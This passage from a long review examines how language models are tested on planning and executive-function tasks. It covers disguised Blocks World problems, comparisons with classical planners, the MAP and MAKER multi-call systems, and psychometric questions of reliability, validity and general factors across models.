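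Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 problems impossible by adding a goal that contradicted the others. o1-preview recognised 27 of these as impossible, gave an empty plan for 19 and gave a full plan for 54. With random strings as names, it recognised only 16, and it wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 original problems in an average of 0.12 seconds each on a personal computer. o1-preview took 40 seconds on plain problems and 83 on those with misleading words, and cost about $42 per 100 problems.

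### Reasoning models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocks World problems with up to 477 blocks. The models received formal descriptions instead of English and had one attempt at each problem, without tools. Any valid plan counted as a solution. The disguised version replaced every name with a random string. The conventional planners used for comparison had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory per problem.

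The first two results columns show how many of the 45 Blocks World problems were solved, and the last two show the total solved out of 360. The paper has been revised since 2025 to include Gemini 3.1 Pro. LAMA and Scorpion Maidu are classical planners, and Scorpion Maidu won a track of the 2023 competition.

| Solver | Blocks World, plain | Blocks World, disguised | All, plain | All, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
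| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 28 | 28 | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |

These results overturn the earlier conclusion that language models are too unreliable at planning problems to compete with planners. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Maidu comes from two domains with repetitive plans, making sandwiches and collecting spanners. Without them, Maidu solves 181 problems and Gemini 156. Maidu is well ahead in coordinating planetary rovers and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where a bad push can be impossible to undo.

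In Blocks World, Gemini often followed a fixed recipe that starts by putting every block on the table, so its high score there is weaker evidence of search than it seems from the number of blocks. The scores still show that reasoning models can produce very long plans. Several plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for moving passengers by lift, far more than an eight-disc Tower of Hanoi takes.

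*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) examined plan length. On block-stacking problems with scrambled names, Gemini 3 often found plans at or near the shortest possible length, while the plans of LAMA, a classical planner, got longer than necessary as the towers grew. Finding such short plans is better evidence of looking ahead than a count of valid plans. But LAMA does not aim for the shortest plan, and Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners remain clearly better when the shortest plan is required. Gemini 3 also began to fail intermittently on the hardest problems.

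No comparable scores could be found for models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Remembered plans or unfamiliar names

Valmeekam and colleagues interpret the sharp drop in scores when names are disguised as a sign that models match patterns they have seen before. They argue that a model that reasons should still solve the problems after the names change. GPT-4's copying of the example fits this interpretation, as does GPT-3's score on plain problems, which rose to only about 20% after fine-tuning on Blocks World plans.

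The other possibility is that a model can plan but has trouble representing a problem when the names do not help. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed progressively more terms in Blocks World problems without changing the shortest plans. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no terms renamed to 40% with all renamed. The model never refused to answer, but it produced more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions were not met. These errors suggest trouble using the terms, but a model that relied on familiar patterns could make them too.

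*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B on 300 four-block problems under 15 disguises. The model solved 96% of the plain problems but only 5% to 47% of the disguised ones, depending on the replacement words. It did worst when the new words formed a coherent story, such as planting and harvesting. If the model had only lost access to remembered plans, all unrelated words should have hurt its performance about equally. Words with a strong competing meaning apparently also interfere, much as the word "green" does in a Stroop task.

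Kharlapenko and colleagues also recorded the model's internal vectors for each action. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens of reasoning, the vectors for the same action under different disguises became more alike. When they inserted vectors from late in successful attempts into the early part of new ones, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. The model therefore does worse on disguised problems partly because it represents the actions poorly, though inserting the vectors closed only a small part of the gap with plain problems.

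Before its reasoning training, the same model adapted its vectors similarly when it read QwQ's reasoning. The training may therefore have helped mainly by making the model write enough text for the adaptation to happen. This would explain why standard models, which write much less, did so badly.

Memory still plays some part. QwQ recognised Blocks World behind one disguise made of random strings and solved those problems with about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognised four of their eight domains under disguise. It solved seven fewer problems in those four domains than it did with plain names, and also seven fewer in the four it never recognised, so recognition doesn't explain its strong score on disguised problems. Because the problems were new, recognising a domain also didn't mean remembering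 a plan.

The retrieval explanation fits the standard models of 2023 and 2024 reasonably well, but it cannot account for a model that solves 231 newly generated problems with meaningless names.

### What people do

The human data cover only plain problems. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one problem each from the set of 600, with the same rules as the models and a solved example. Thirty-nine found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. The 11 failed plans each included an action that the rules did not allow. In a second study, 39 of 49 people working without help succeeded. People did far better than GPT-4, but o1-preview scored 98% on the same set of problems, higher than people did in either study.

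No results could be found for people on the disguised problems. People might well do worse on them, at least until they noticed that "craves" works like "on top of" and translated the problem back into blocks. That would not show that they had solved the plain version only by remembering plans. Names don't affect a classical planner because it cannot use their meanings, so being unaffected by names is a poor test of whether a model or a person is reasoning.

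## Splitting a planning task among several model calls

A language model can often recognise an illegal move when asked about it directly, yet still include that move in a plan. Some researchers therefore write a program that calls the model many times, gives each call one small job and combines the answers. The program supplies some of the control that executive functions provide in people, so it is harder to judge the model's own ability from a high score.

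### Six jobs for one model

In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) built a system of this kind called the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP). They started from the observation that models invented connections in CogEval but correctly identified them as invalid when asked about them separately. A journal version appeared in Nature Communications in 2025 as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*.

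MAP has six modules. Each is a separate call to the same model, usually GPT-4, with its own instructions and up to three worked examples. Most of the modules have a proposed counterpart in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that neuroscientists consider important for planning.

| Module | Job | Proposed counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | sets an intermediate goal | anterior prefrontal cortex |
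| Actor | proposes two possible actions | none named |
| Monitor | checks the actions against the rules | anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | works out the state each action leads to | orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | estimates how far that state is from the goal | orbitofrontal cortex |
| Orchestrator | decides whether the goal has been reached | anterior prefrontal cortex |

The system only loosely resembles the brain. The anterior cingulate cortex is known for detecting conflict between competing responses, as in the Stroop task, whereas the Monitor checks a move against written rules. Mondal and colleagues also say they added the Monitor and the Orchestrator to make up for weaknesses of language models. The system's results therefore don't show that any improvement comes from copying the brain's division of labour.

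### One move through the loop

Mondal and colleagues disguised the Tower of Hanoi as a puzzle about moving numbers between three lists. In terms of discs and pegs, all three discs start on peg A and must end up on peg C. MAP chooses its first move as follows.

1. The TaskDecomposer works out that disc 3 must reach C and that discs 1 and 2 are in the way. It sets the subgoal of having both of them on B.
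2. The Orchestrator compares the pegs with the subgoal and finds that they don't match.
3. The Actor proposes two moves. If one of them is to move disc 2, the Monitor objects that disc 1 is on top of it, and the Actor tries again. The only legal moves are disc 1 to B and disc 1 to C.
4. The Predictor writes out the arrangement after each move.
5. The Actor, Monitor and Predictor look one move further from each of these arrangements.
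6. The Evaluator estimates how many moves each final arrangement is from the subgoal, and the program chooses the first move that leads to the lowest estimate.

The right choice is to move disc 1 to C. Disc 2 can then go to B, which leaves the subgoal one move away. The program adds the chosen move to the plan and repeats the process from the predicted arrangement.

The Evaluator can get this wrong. Its formula, which GPT-4 wrote, adds up each disc's distance from its proper height and a penalty for each disc on the wrong peg. If disc 1 goes to B and disc 2 to C, the subgoal is three moves away. The formula still gives this arrangement the same score as the good one, because both have one disc a level too low and one disc on the wrong peg. The program breaks ties at random, so if the Actor proposes both sequences, the first move may be random.

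### Scores, missing modules and cost

Three discs have 26 possible starting arrangements, excluding the goal, and none needs more than seven moves to solve. Mondal and colleagues tested 24 of them and used the other two as examples. They also tested four-disc problems and routes through the 15-place community graph on which GPT-4 had failed in CogEval. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

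| Method, all with GPT-4 | Three discs | Four discs | Four-step path | Detour | Changed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 11 | 2 | 20 | 54 | 31 |
| With worked examples | 46 | 1 | 42 | 38 | 54 |
| With chain-of-thought examples | 42 | 5 | 47 | 69 | 54 |
| Tree of thoughts | 6 | 0 | 50 | 33 | 36 |
| MAP | 74 | 24 | 95 | 85 | 48 |

In tree of thoughts, an earlier system, a model proposes partial solutions, rates them and searches among them. Its scores and most of MAP's are averages over several plans per problem. If only the best plan counts, tree of thoughts solves every detour problem, but the best plan isn't known in advance.

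In a talk with the same title as the journal article, Easterbrook and Momennejad report an improvement on the Tower of Hanoi from 11% to 74%. This improvement overstates what the architecture adds, because MAP's modules have worked examples and GPT-4 scored 11% without any. The TaskDecomposer's prompt also explains the puzzle's recursive strategy. GPT-4 solved 50% when given the same strategy and chain-of-thought examples, so the remaining 24 points are a fairer estimate of the architecture's contribution.

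MAP used neither the TaskDecomposer nor tree search on four-step paths, so proposing and checking one step at a time was enough for a large improvement. MAP had no advantage when the rewards changed, the closest of these tests to classic revaluation. That test had only 13 problems, so the small differences between scores, which ranged from 48% to 54%, mean little.

Removing the TaskDecomposer lowered the three-disc score from 74% to 50%. Removing tree search instead lowered it to 32%, and removing only the Monitor lowered it to 27%. Without the Monitor, 31% of the proposed moves were illegal. The scores without tree search and without the Monitor are below the 46% that GPT-4 got with worked examples in a single prompt, so splitting a task among several calls does not help by itself.

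Mondal and colleagues examined one run in which MAP failed six of the 24 problems. The Monitor, Predictor and Orchestrator made no mistakes. The Actor and the Evaluator were at fault in all six, and in five the plan returned to an earlier arrangement. Unlike the loops that Su and colleagues found, these can't come from imitating earlier moves, because the Actor sees only the current arrangement and the goal. GPT-4 evidently had trouble choosing among legal moves, but an Actor that can't see its past moves also can't detect a loop.

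MAP averaged 149 calls and about 109,000 input tokens per three-disc problem, compared with one call and 811 tokens for GPT-4 with worked examples. A version of MAP that reused answers to repeated prompts needed 42 calls and solved 77% of the problems. Extra calls alone don't explain the improvement, since tree of thoughts used 46 calls and solved 6%. Searching two moves ahead instead of one raised the share MAP solved from 55% to 72%, but searching three moves ahead gave 69%.

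### A million moves without an error

MAP uses its calls to choose a move, while MAKER, the system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, uses them to make sure that a prescribed move is carried out correctly. Meyerson and colleagues had MAKER solve a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small standard model, and asked for one move per call.

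Each prompt contains the current arrangement, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next move, which is to alternate between moving disc 1 around the pegs and making the only legal move with another disc. The model replies with its move and the resulting arrangement, and the program passes both to the next call.

The program discards replies that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Meyerson and colleagues found that replies over about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one overlong reply, the model treated disc 2 as movable from under disc 1, listed several "legal" moves where the rule should have left only one, and kept rechecking until it ran out of tokens.

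For each move, the program collects replies until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Let *p* be the probability that a single reply is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong replies agree with one another. If *p* is above one half, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power *s* gives the probability of completing *s* moves without an error. With an error rate of 0.1%, (1 − *p*)/*p* is about 0.001. Requiring a lead of three votes cubes this ratio, so the chance of a wrong move is about one in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance of any error is about one in a thousand.

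| Error rate per reply | First reply wins | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead needed for 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | almost 0% | 35% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 3 |
| 1% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 34% | 98.9% | 4 |
| 10% | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 8 |

For a target probability of success *t*, the lead required is approximately

*k* ≈ ln(*s* / ln(1/*t*)) / ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rounded up.

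The lead in votes that an answer needs to win grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes at each step. At an error rate of 0.1%, a lead of four would be enough for a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 30 discs, which takes more than a billion moves. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, which took more than three million replies. Voting takes the least computation on single moves, because two longer answers agree only if every move in them agrees.

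The formula assumes that errors are independent and that every move is equally hard. One move needed 18 votes because the model repeatedly mistook the bottom disc on a peg for the top one. If that mistake had been more common than the right answer, collecting more votes would have made a wrong result more likely. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) calls the method "stochastic redundancy", meaning that it repeats a fallible process and does not prove that any answer is correct.

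### Crediting the model, the program or the designer

In MAKER, the model applied a rule from its prompt to an arrangement of discs, also given in the prompt. The program tracked the discs, filtered the replies and counted votes. The designers supplied the rule and decided to treat each move as one step.

The rule for choosing moves probably mattered more than the splitting. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, still failed at about eight discs and above when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split the puzzle into stages, and they don't mention supplying such a rule. MAKER's prompt supplies one, along with the previous move, which shows whether disc 1 goes next. With a 0.1% error rate, MAKER would solve most eight-disc towers even without voting, but it needs voting to solve 20 discs.

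Meyerson and colleagues also found that when the model only had to apply a rule in a fresh prompt, its error rate per move stayed about the same as they added discs. This suggests that the early errors on Apple's largest towers had more to do with choosing moves or keeping track of a long solution than with the number of discs.

MAKER's success is not evidence that the model can plan, because the model never has to compare alternatives. Cognizant's own account of the work, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes it as "flawless execution of a known plan", although the headline calls it reasoning. Meyerson and colleagues point out that the rule the model was given is the one language models most often suggest when they aren't given one. The model may therefore have been able to supply the rule itself, but the 20-disc run did not test that.

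The designers did let models choose the steps in a preliminary experiment on multiplication. Some calls proposed ways to divide a problem in two, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. More of this success came from the model's own planning, but the designers still limited how often it could divide a problem, and multiplication has a well-known method.

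The model deserves more credit for MAP's success, since the Actor and the Evaluator do choose between moves. With Llama 3 70B in place of GPT-4, MAP's score on three discs falls from 74% to 50%. GPT-4 without MAP also scores 50%, even when given chain-of-thought examples and the strategy. The 74% therefore depends on both GPT-4 and MAP, and reporting it as GPT-4's planning score would be misleading. Similarly, a psychologist who stopped a patient's illegal moves and kept track of the goals would not record the result as the patient's unaided performance.

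### Reasoning models and outside control

Reasoning models can propose moves, check them and backtrack within one chain of thought. According to the survey *Toward large reasoning models*, systems that control a model from outside program its "thinking patterns" without further training, often using more computation for each answer. In a reasoning model, training has built some of this control into the weights, so a score obtained without outside tools is easier to credit to the model.

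The reasoning model o1-preview has also done better than a reduced version of MAP on at least one task. On Blocks World problems disguised with misleading words, GPT-4 solved 11% with chain-of-thought examples and 27% with a version of MAP that left out tree search to save money. o1-preview later solved 53% of them from a single prompt with no examples. It may also have been a stronger model before it was trained to reason, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. No test of MAP with a reasoning model could be found, so it is unclear whether the separate modules would still help such a model.

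Outside control has an advantage on very long tasks because each MAKER call starts from a short, fresh prompt, while a chain of thought retains earlier mistakes. Reasoning models need this help less than they used to. GPT-5 has written a valid plan of 1,729 steps in one response, though that is still far short of a million steps. Training in reasoning adds little once a designer has reduced a task to applying a rule. When Meyerson and colleagues compared models on single moves, small standard models made about as few errors as more advanced reasoning models.

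## Statistical evidence on what the scores measure

Even when a model gets a high score without outside help, the score may reflect something other than planning or flexibility. Psychologists have the same doubt about human tests, so they check statistically whether a test gives consistent scores, whether those scores agree with scores on similar tests, whether they predict behaviour elsewhere, and whether the test works the same way in different groups. For these tasks, the results in people are mixed, and there is much less evidence on language models.

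### Reliability in people

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between people instead of error. Psychologists estimate it by giving a test twice or by checking whether its parts rank people in the same order. If Tower of London scores have low reliability, the same person might have ranked much higher or lower on another set of problems.

In the table below, the Tower of London figures come from *Assessing Planning Ability Across the Adult Life Span* and the Tower of Hanoi figures from *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders*. In *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, Steinke, Kopp and Lange (2021) gave a computerised version of card sorting to 375 young volunteers. The last figure is from the card-sorting manual, quoted in *Case report*, a paper about a patient with anorexia.

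| Test | Kind of reliability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of London, original 12 problems | agreement between problems | 0.25 |
| Tower of London, 30 selected problems | agreement between problems | 0.79 |
| Tower of Hanoi, original version | agreement between problems | 0.37 |
| Tower of Hanoi, revised version | agreement between problems | 0.40 to 0.77 |
| Card sorting, perseverative errors, computerised | agreement between halves | above 0.90 |
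| Card sorting, perseverative errors, manual | retest after about a month | 0.52 |

Using better problems made the Tower of London much more reliable. The two card-sorting figures differ partly because one compares answers within a single sitting and the other compares two sittings. By the second sitting, people know that the rule can change, so the test is not quite the same.

### Tests that should agree

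Convergent evidence means that tests of the same ability correlate. Discriminant evidence means that they correlate less with tests of other abilities. If card sorting measures set-shifting, people who make few perseverative errors should also do well on other switching tasks, and the correlation with digit span should be weaker. If both correlations were equally strong, card sorting might only measure how good someone is at tests in general.

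Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The unity and diversity of executive functions*, looked for both kinds of evidence in 137 college students. The students took three simple tasks for each of updating, inhibition and shifting, along with more complex tasks such as card sorting and the Tower of Hanoi. The analysis treats the score on each simple task *i* as

*x*ᵢ = λᵢ*f* + *e*ᵢ,

where *f* is the person's level of the ability, the loading λᵢ is how strongly the task depends on it, and *e*ᵢ is everything else that affects the score. Nobody can observe *f* directly, so researchers estimate it from what the three tasks have in common.

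The three abilities were moderately correlated but clearly separable. Card sorting was most strongly related to shifting, which fits the usual interpretation of the task. The Tower of Hanoi was most strongly related to inhibition, so students' scores on this planning puzzle may partly reflect how well they resist moves that only look like progress.

*Bilingual advantages in executive functioning* reports loadings from 0.40 to 0.71 in this line of work. Two tasks that share only one ability should correlate at the product of their loadings, so even a successful model implies fairly weak correlations, between about 0.2 and 0.5. When researchers added a common executive ability to the model, updating and shifting remained partly distinct, but inhibition was no longer separable from the common ability.

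The factor structure also varies between samples. A later review, also titled *The unity and diversity of executive functions*, covered 46 samples with 9,756 people. It found that the most frequently accepted model depended on age, with only one or two factors in preschool children. Huizinga, Dolan and Van der Molen (2006) found separate factors for working memory and shifting, but their inhibition tasks were unrelated to one another. Card sorting depended most on working memory in every age group they tested, whereas in Miyake's students it depended most on shifting.

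### Weak correlations and noisy tasks

*Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) lists 12 studies in which the correlation between Stroop and flanker scores ranges from −0.05 to 0.23. The two tasks may require different abilities, or they may measure the same ability too noisily for a correlation to appear.

Noise could easily hide a strong correlation. Across 24 tasks, Rouder and colleagues estimate that the noise in single responses is about eight times as large as the true differences between people. If both are standard deviations, the reliability of a Stroop effect based on *L* trials per condition is

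1 / (1 + 2 × 8² / *L*).

The 2 is there because the effect is the difference between two averages, each with its own noise. Reliability is 0.44 with 100 trials per condition and 0.89 with 1,000. With 100 trials, two tasks whose true correlation is 0.78 would appear to correlate at about 0.34. Rouder and colleagues also tried statistical models that separate noise from true differences, but in typical studies the estimates were too imprecise to show whether inhibition is one ability.

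An older correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The Towers of London and Hanoi correlate at only 0.37. With reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.37 for the original versions, the corrected correlation is 1.22, which is impossible. Those reliabilities come from different samples, and the correction is also erratic whenever reliability is low. In a simulation by Rouder and colleagues with a true correlation of 0.80, it gave values from 0.38 to 1.72. The low correlation between the towers is therefore weak evidence that they measure different abilities.

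More trials would reduce noise but not solve task impurity. *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology* points out that a poor score on a spatial n-back task could come from weak updating, weak executive control in general, or trouble processing spatial positions. Researchers can reduce the problem by using several tasks with different materials, which are less likely to share a skill unrelated to executive function. This safeguard is missing when a person or model is scored on a single tower or card-sorting task.

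### Predicting behaviour and comparing groups

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict behaviour outside the test. Comparing groups that should differ gives related evidence. *Iowa Gambling Task performance in individuals with schizophrenia* reports that one version of the tower puzzle distinguishes people with traumatic brain injury from people without it. The same test has a retest reliability of only 0.41 to 0.51, so it can be a poor basis for ranking individuals even though it detects a difference between groups.

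Measurement invariance means that a test relates to the ability in the same way in every group, so people with the same ability have the same expected score whichever group they belong to. If young children confused the symbols on the sorting cards, for example, they would score lower than adults who were no better at switching, and the gap would exaggerate the difference in flexibility. To establish invariance, researchers need to show that the loadings in the formula above are the same in both groups, and that people with the same ability get the same average score.

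Using scores to judge whether people or language models have more of an ability also requires invariance. Invariance is harder to establish here than between children and adults, because the model reads a description of each card and can usually reread its earlier answers.

### What benchmark designers check

Designers of tests for language models often skip these checks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and the language model GPT-4o mini cut them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected the 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered 21 questions about each.

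| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Present some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare the benchmark with others of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compare models with people | 32.4% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Among the papers that gave a definition, 47.8% defined something whose meaning researchers dispute. The 53.4% that presented evidence of validity includes papers that only argued their tasks were realistic, so it is a generous count. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the percentages are approximate. The percentages also describe only what designers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never checked.

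Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing side skills, such as following a required answer format. Hu and Lewis did something similar for n-back by making models name the letters they were comparing.

Reliability also needs a different check in models. In a simple retest at a temperature near zero, the answers would barely vary, so reliability would look nearly perfect. A more useful retest would use new items and several versions of the prompt. De Langis and colleagues, for example, averaged card-sorting accuracy over 30 prompt versions.

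### One general factor across models

Several researchers have treated models as the participants in a psychological study and benchmarks as the tests. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed ten benchmarks across 156 models and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, though it uses three factors for its predictions. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variance across five benchmarks and 19 models. In human intelligence testing, the first factor typically accounts for 40% to 60%.

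Such a factor does not require a shared ability. Suppose card-sorting, n-back and tower scores each correlate at 0.8 with a model's scale, meaning its size and amount of training, and have nothing else in common. Each pair of scores then correlates at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The first factor, calculated as a principal component (the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance), explains

(1 + 2 × 0.64) / 3 = 76%

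of the variance. Children between four and fourteen would produce a similar result on tests of vocabulary, running speed and reach, because all three improve with age.

Krakauer gives further reasons for caution. Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so early models tend to do badly on every benchmark and later ones well. Developers also train their models on overlapping text and try to raise scores on known benchmarks. Psychologists usually test unrelated people, but many open models are modified copies of the same few originals, so their scores are not independent.

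In a separate analysis of four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first factor's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. This could mean models are becoming more specialised, but the later figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor.

Controlling for one other ability does not rule out the influence of scale and training either. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a creativity factor that explains 81.5% of the variance across 83 models and six domains, and 76.8% after controlling for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *AGC-Bench* concludes that creativity is not just reasoning. But a reasoning score is only a rough measure of scale and training, so both could still contribute to the factor after this control.

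### Separating size from ability

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. The average correlation between two sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when Kearns tried to account for model size by removing the part of each score that was predictable from the number of parameters.

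An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the variance that the factors explained, and size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then fitted a "structured capabilities model", which can be written in two steps:

ability = weight × log(size) + remainder,

score = loading × ability + error.

Larger models therefore tend to have more of each ability, but two models of the same size can differ, and a score can be wrong for reasons specific to one benchmark. Kearns also transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%. If *B* is the share of correct answers and *c* the share expected from guessing, the main part of the transformation is

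log((*B* − *c*) / (1 − *B*)).

On questions with two options, an improvement from 90% to 95% then counts twice as much as one from 70% to 75%.

The dominant factor disappeared, and three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. The first is strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on common sense and some kinds of reasoning, and the third on keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor is mostly a proxy for size.

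The results only partly support this. With transformed scores but no size term, the three factors' shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with the size term, so the transformation probably did more to break up the dominant factor. The new model also predicted scores on unseen sets of questions better on average than an existing method, but the difference was far from significant (*p* = 0.64). The correlation of 0.48 that remained after controlling for size could come from a shared ability, or from the quality and amount of training, which the number of parameters does not capture.

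### Definitions based on human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose to define artificial general intelligence by a list of human abilities. According to Krakauer, a system qualifies under their definition if its abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base the definition on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which places general ability at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and knowledge below it, and narrower skills below those abilities.

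Such a list can help describe what a system can do, but the listed abilities need not be separate in models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to sort benchmark scores from 591 models into abilities from this theory. Kearns reports that they could not get an acceptable fit and settled on a general factor plus one that combined reading, writing and specialist knowledge. This does not prove that models lack the separate abilities, because the benchmarks may have measured them poorly.

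### The missing study of executive functions in models

No study was found showing that card-sorting, n-back and tower scores correlate across models as they do across people. Haznitrama and colleagues tested only ten models on their battery, which includes neither n-back nor a tower puzzle. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.37, the correlation between the two tower puzzles in people, would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.34 to 0.81.

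Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, applied convergent, discriminant and predictive checks to four older models and reported that the answers generally passed. But the test was a questionnaire about online shopping, and each model could see its earlier answers as it answered, so the answers may agree because the model stayed consistent with what it had already written. The variation they analyzed was also among repeated answers from the same model, not between models.

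*The Lexicon and Morphosyntax of Child Spanish as Predictors of Inhibition* cites Miyake and colleagues' observation that, in people, correlations between executive tasks such as card sorting and the Tower of Hanoi are typically low and often not significant. A high correlation between the three executive tasks across models would therefore not make models resemble people. If the correlation were 0.8, differences in scale between the models would be an obvious explanation.

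A convincing study would need many separately trained models, several tasks for each executive function, and comparisons between models of similar scale. It would also need control tasks that require little executive function, such as copying a list. If card sorting correlated as strongly with copying as with other switching tasks, researchers would have little reason to treat the card-sorting score as a measure of set-shifting.

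## Arguments over carrying human tests to language models

Most studies that give psychological tasks to language models conclude that a model has the ability a task measures in people if it passes, and lacks that ability if it fails. Both conclusions need further assumptions. A pass is good evidence of the ability only if the model would probably have failed without it, and a failure is good evidence against the ability only if the model would probably have passed with it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that psychologists can make such assumptions about people because they know a lot about how people typically behave, but that nothing guarantees the same assumptions hold for language models.

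Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, liken giving language models human tests to putting a heart monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. The comparison fits personality questionnaires, which have no right answers, better than planning tasks, because a program can check whether a list of moves solves a puzzle, whoever wrote the list. For planning tasks, the dispute is about what a solution or an error shows about how the model produced it.

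### Passing with remembered material

A model can pass a test by recalling material from its training data. Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, notes that developers may have trained the model on the same kind of task, that its training data may have included the test items themselves, or both. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed took items from earlier benchmarks or human exams. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes an older version of the problem, in which developers solved the abstract form of a human intelligence test and wrote the solution into a program, so the program's high score reflected the developers' reasoning.

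Ivanova uses the Winograd Schema Challenge to show that passing a test can be misleading. Each item has an ambiguous pronoun, as in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small." Changing "small" to "large" changes what "it" refers to, so the designers expected a solver to need knowledge of the world. By 2020, language models were more than 90% accurate. But researchers later found that simple word associations were enough to solve over 10% of the items. In a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast, "racecar" goes with "fast" regardless of the rest of the sentence. Models even scored above chance when researchers deleted the trophy and the suitcase from the sentence, which removed the information needed to reason about the answer.

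Researchers usually defend a high score by showing that the model also passes new variants of the test. This rules out recall of the exact answers, but little else. Ivanova warns that if "prize" replaces "trophy" in a test item, a model may still succeed because the two words are closely associated. A model may also remember a method instead of an answer. For example, the textbook rule for the Tower of Hanoi still solves a new ten-disc version with relabelled discs.

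Failing a variant is ambiguous too. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites a test of whether GPT-4 could work out what a character falsely believes. GPT-4 was 97.5% accurate when the story placed an object in a box and 0% accurate when the story placed it on the box. A confused model would probably have got some items right by chance, so the 0% score suggests that GPT-4 kept giving the answer to the familiar story. Lin recommends giving models versions with the same meaning but different wording, and treats systematic differences between them as a sign of retrieval. That inference is unsafe for some tasks. In the disguised Blocks World problems, for example, the new words themselves caused interference.

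A dispute about analogies shows how changing a test can add a new difficulty. Webb and colleagues had reported that language models matched or surpassed the average person on problems such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which the models did badly without a program to help. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible, noting that people also have to keep track of positions in the new alphabet but can look back at it on the page.

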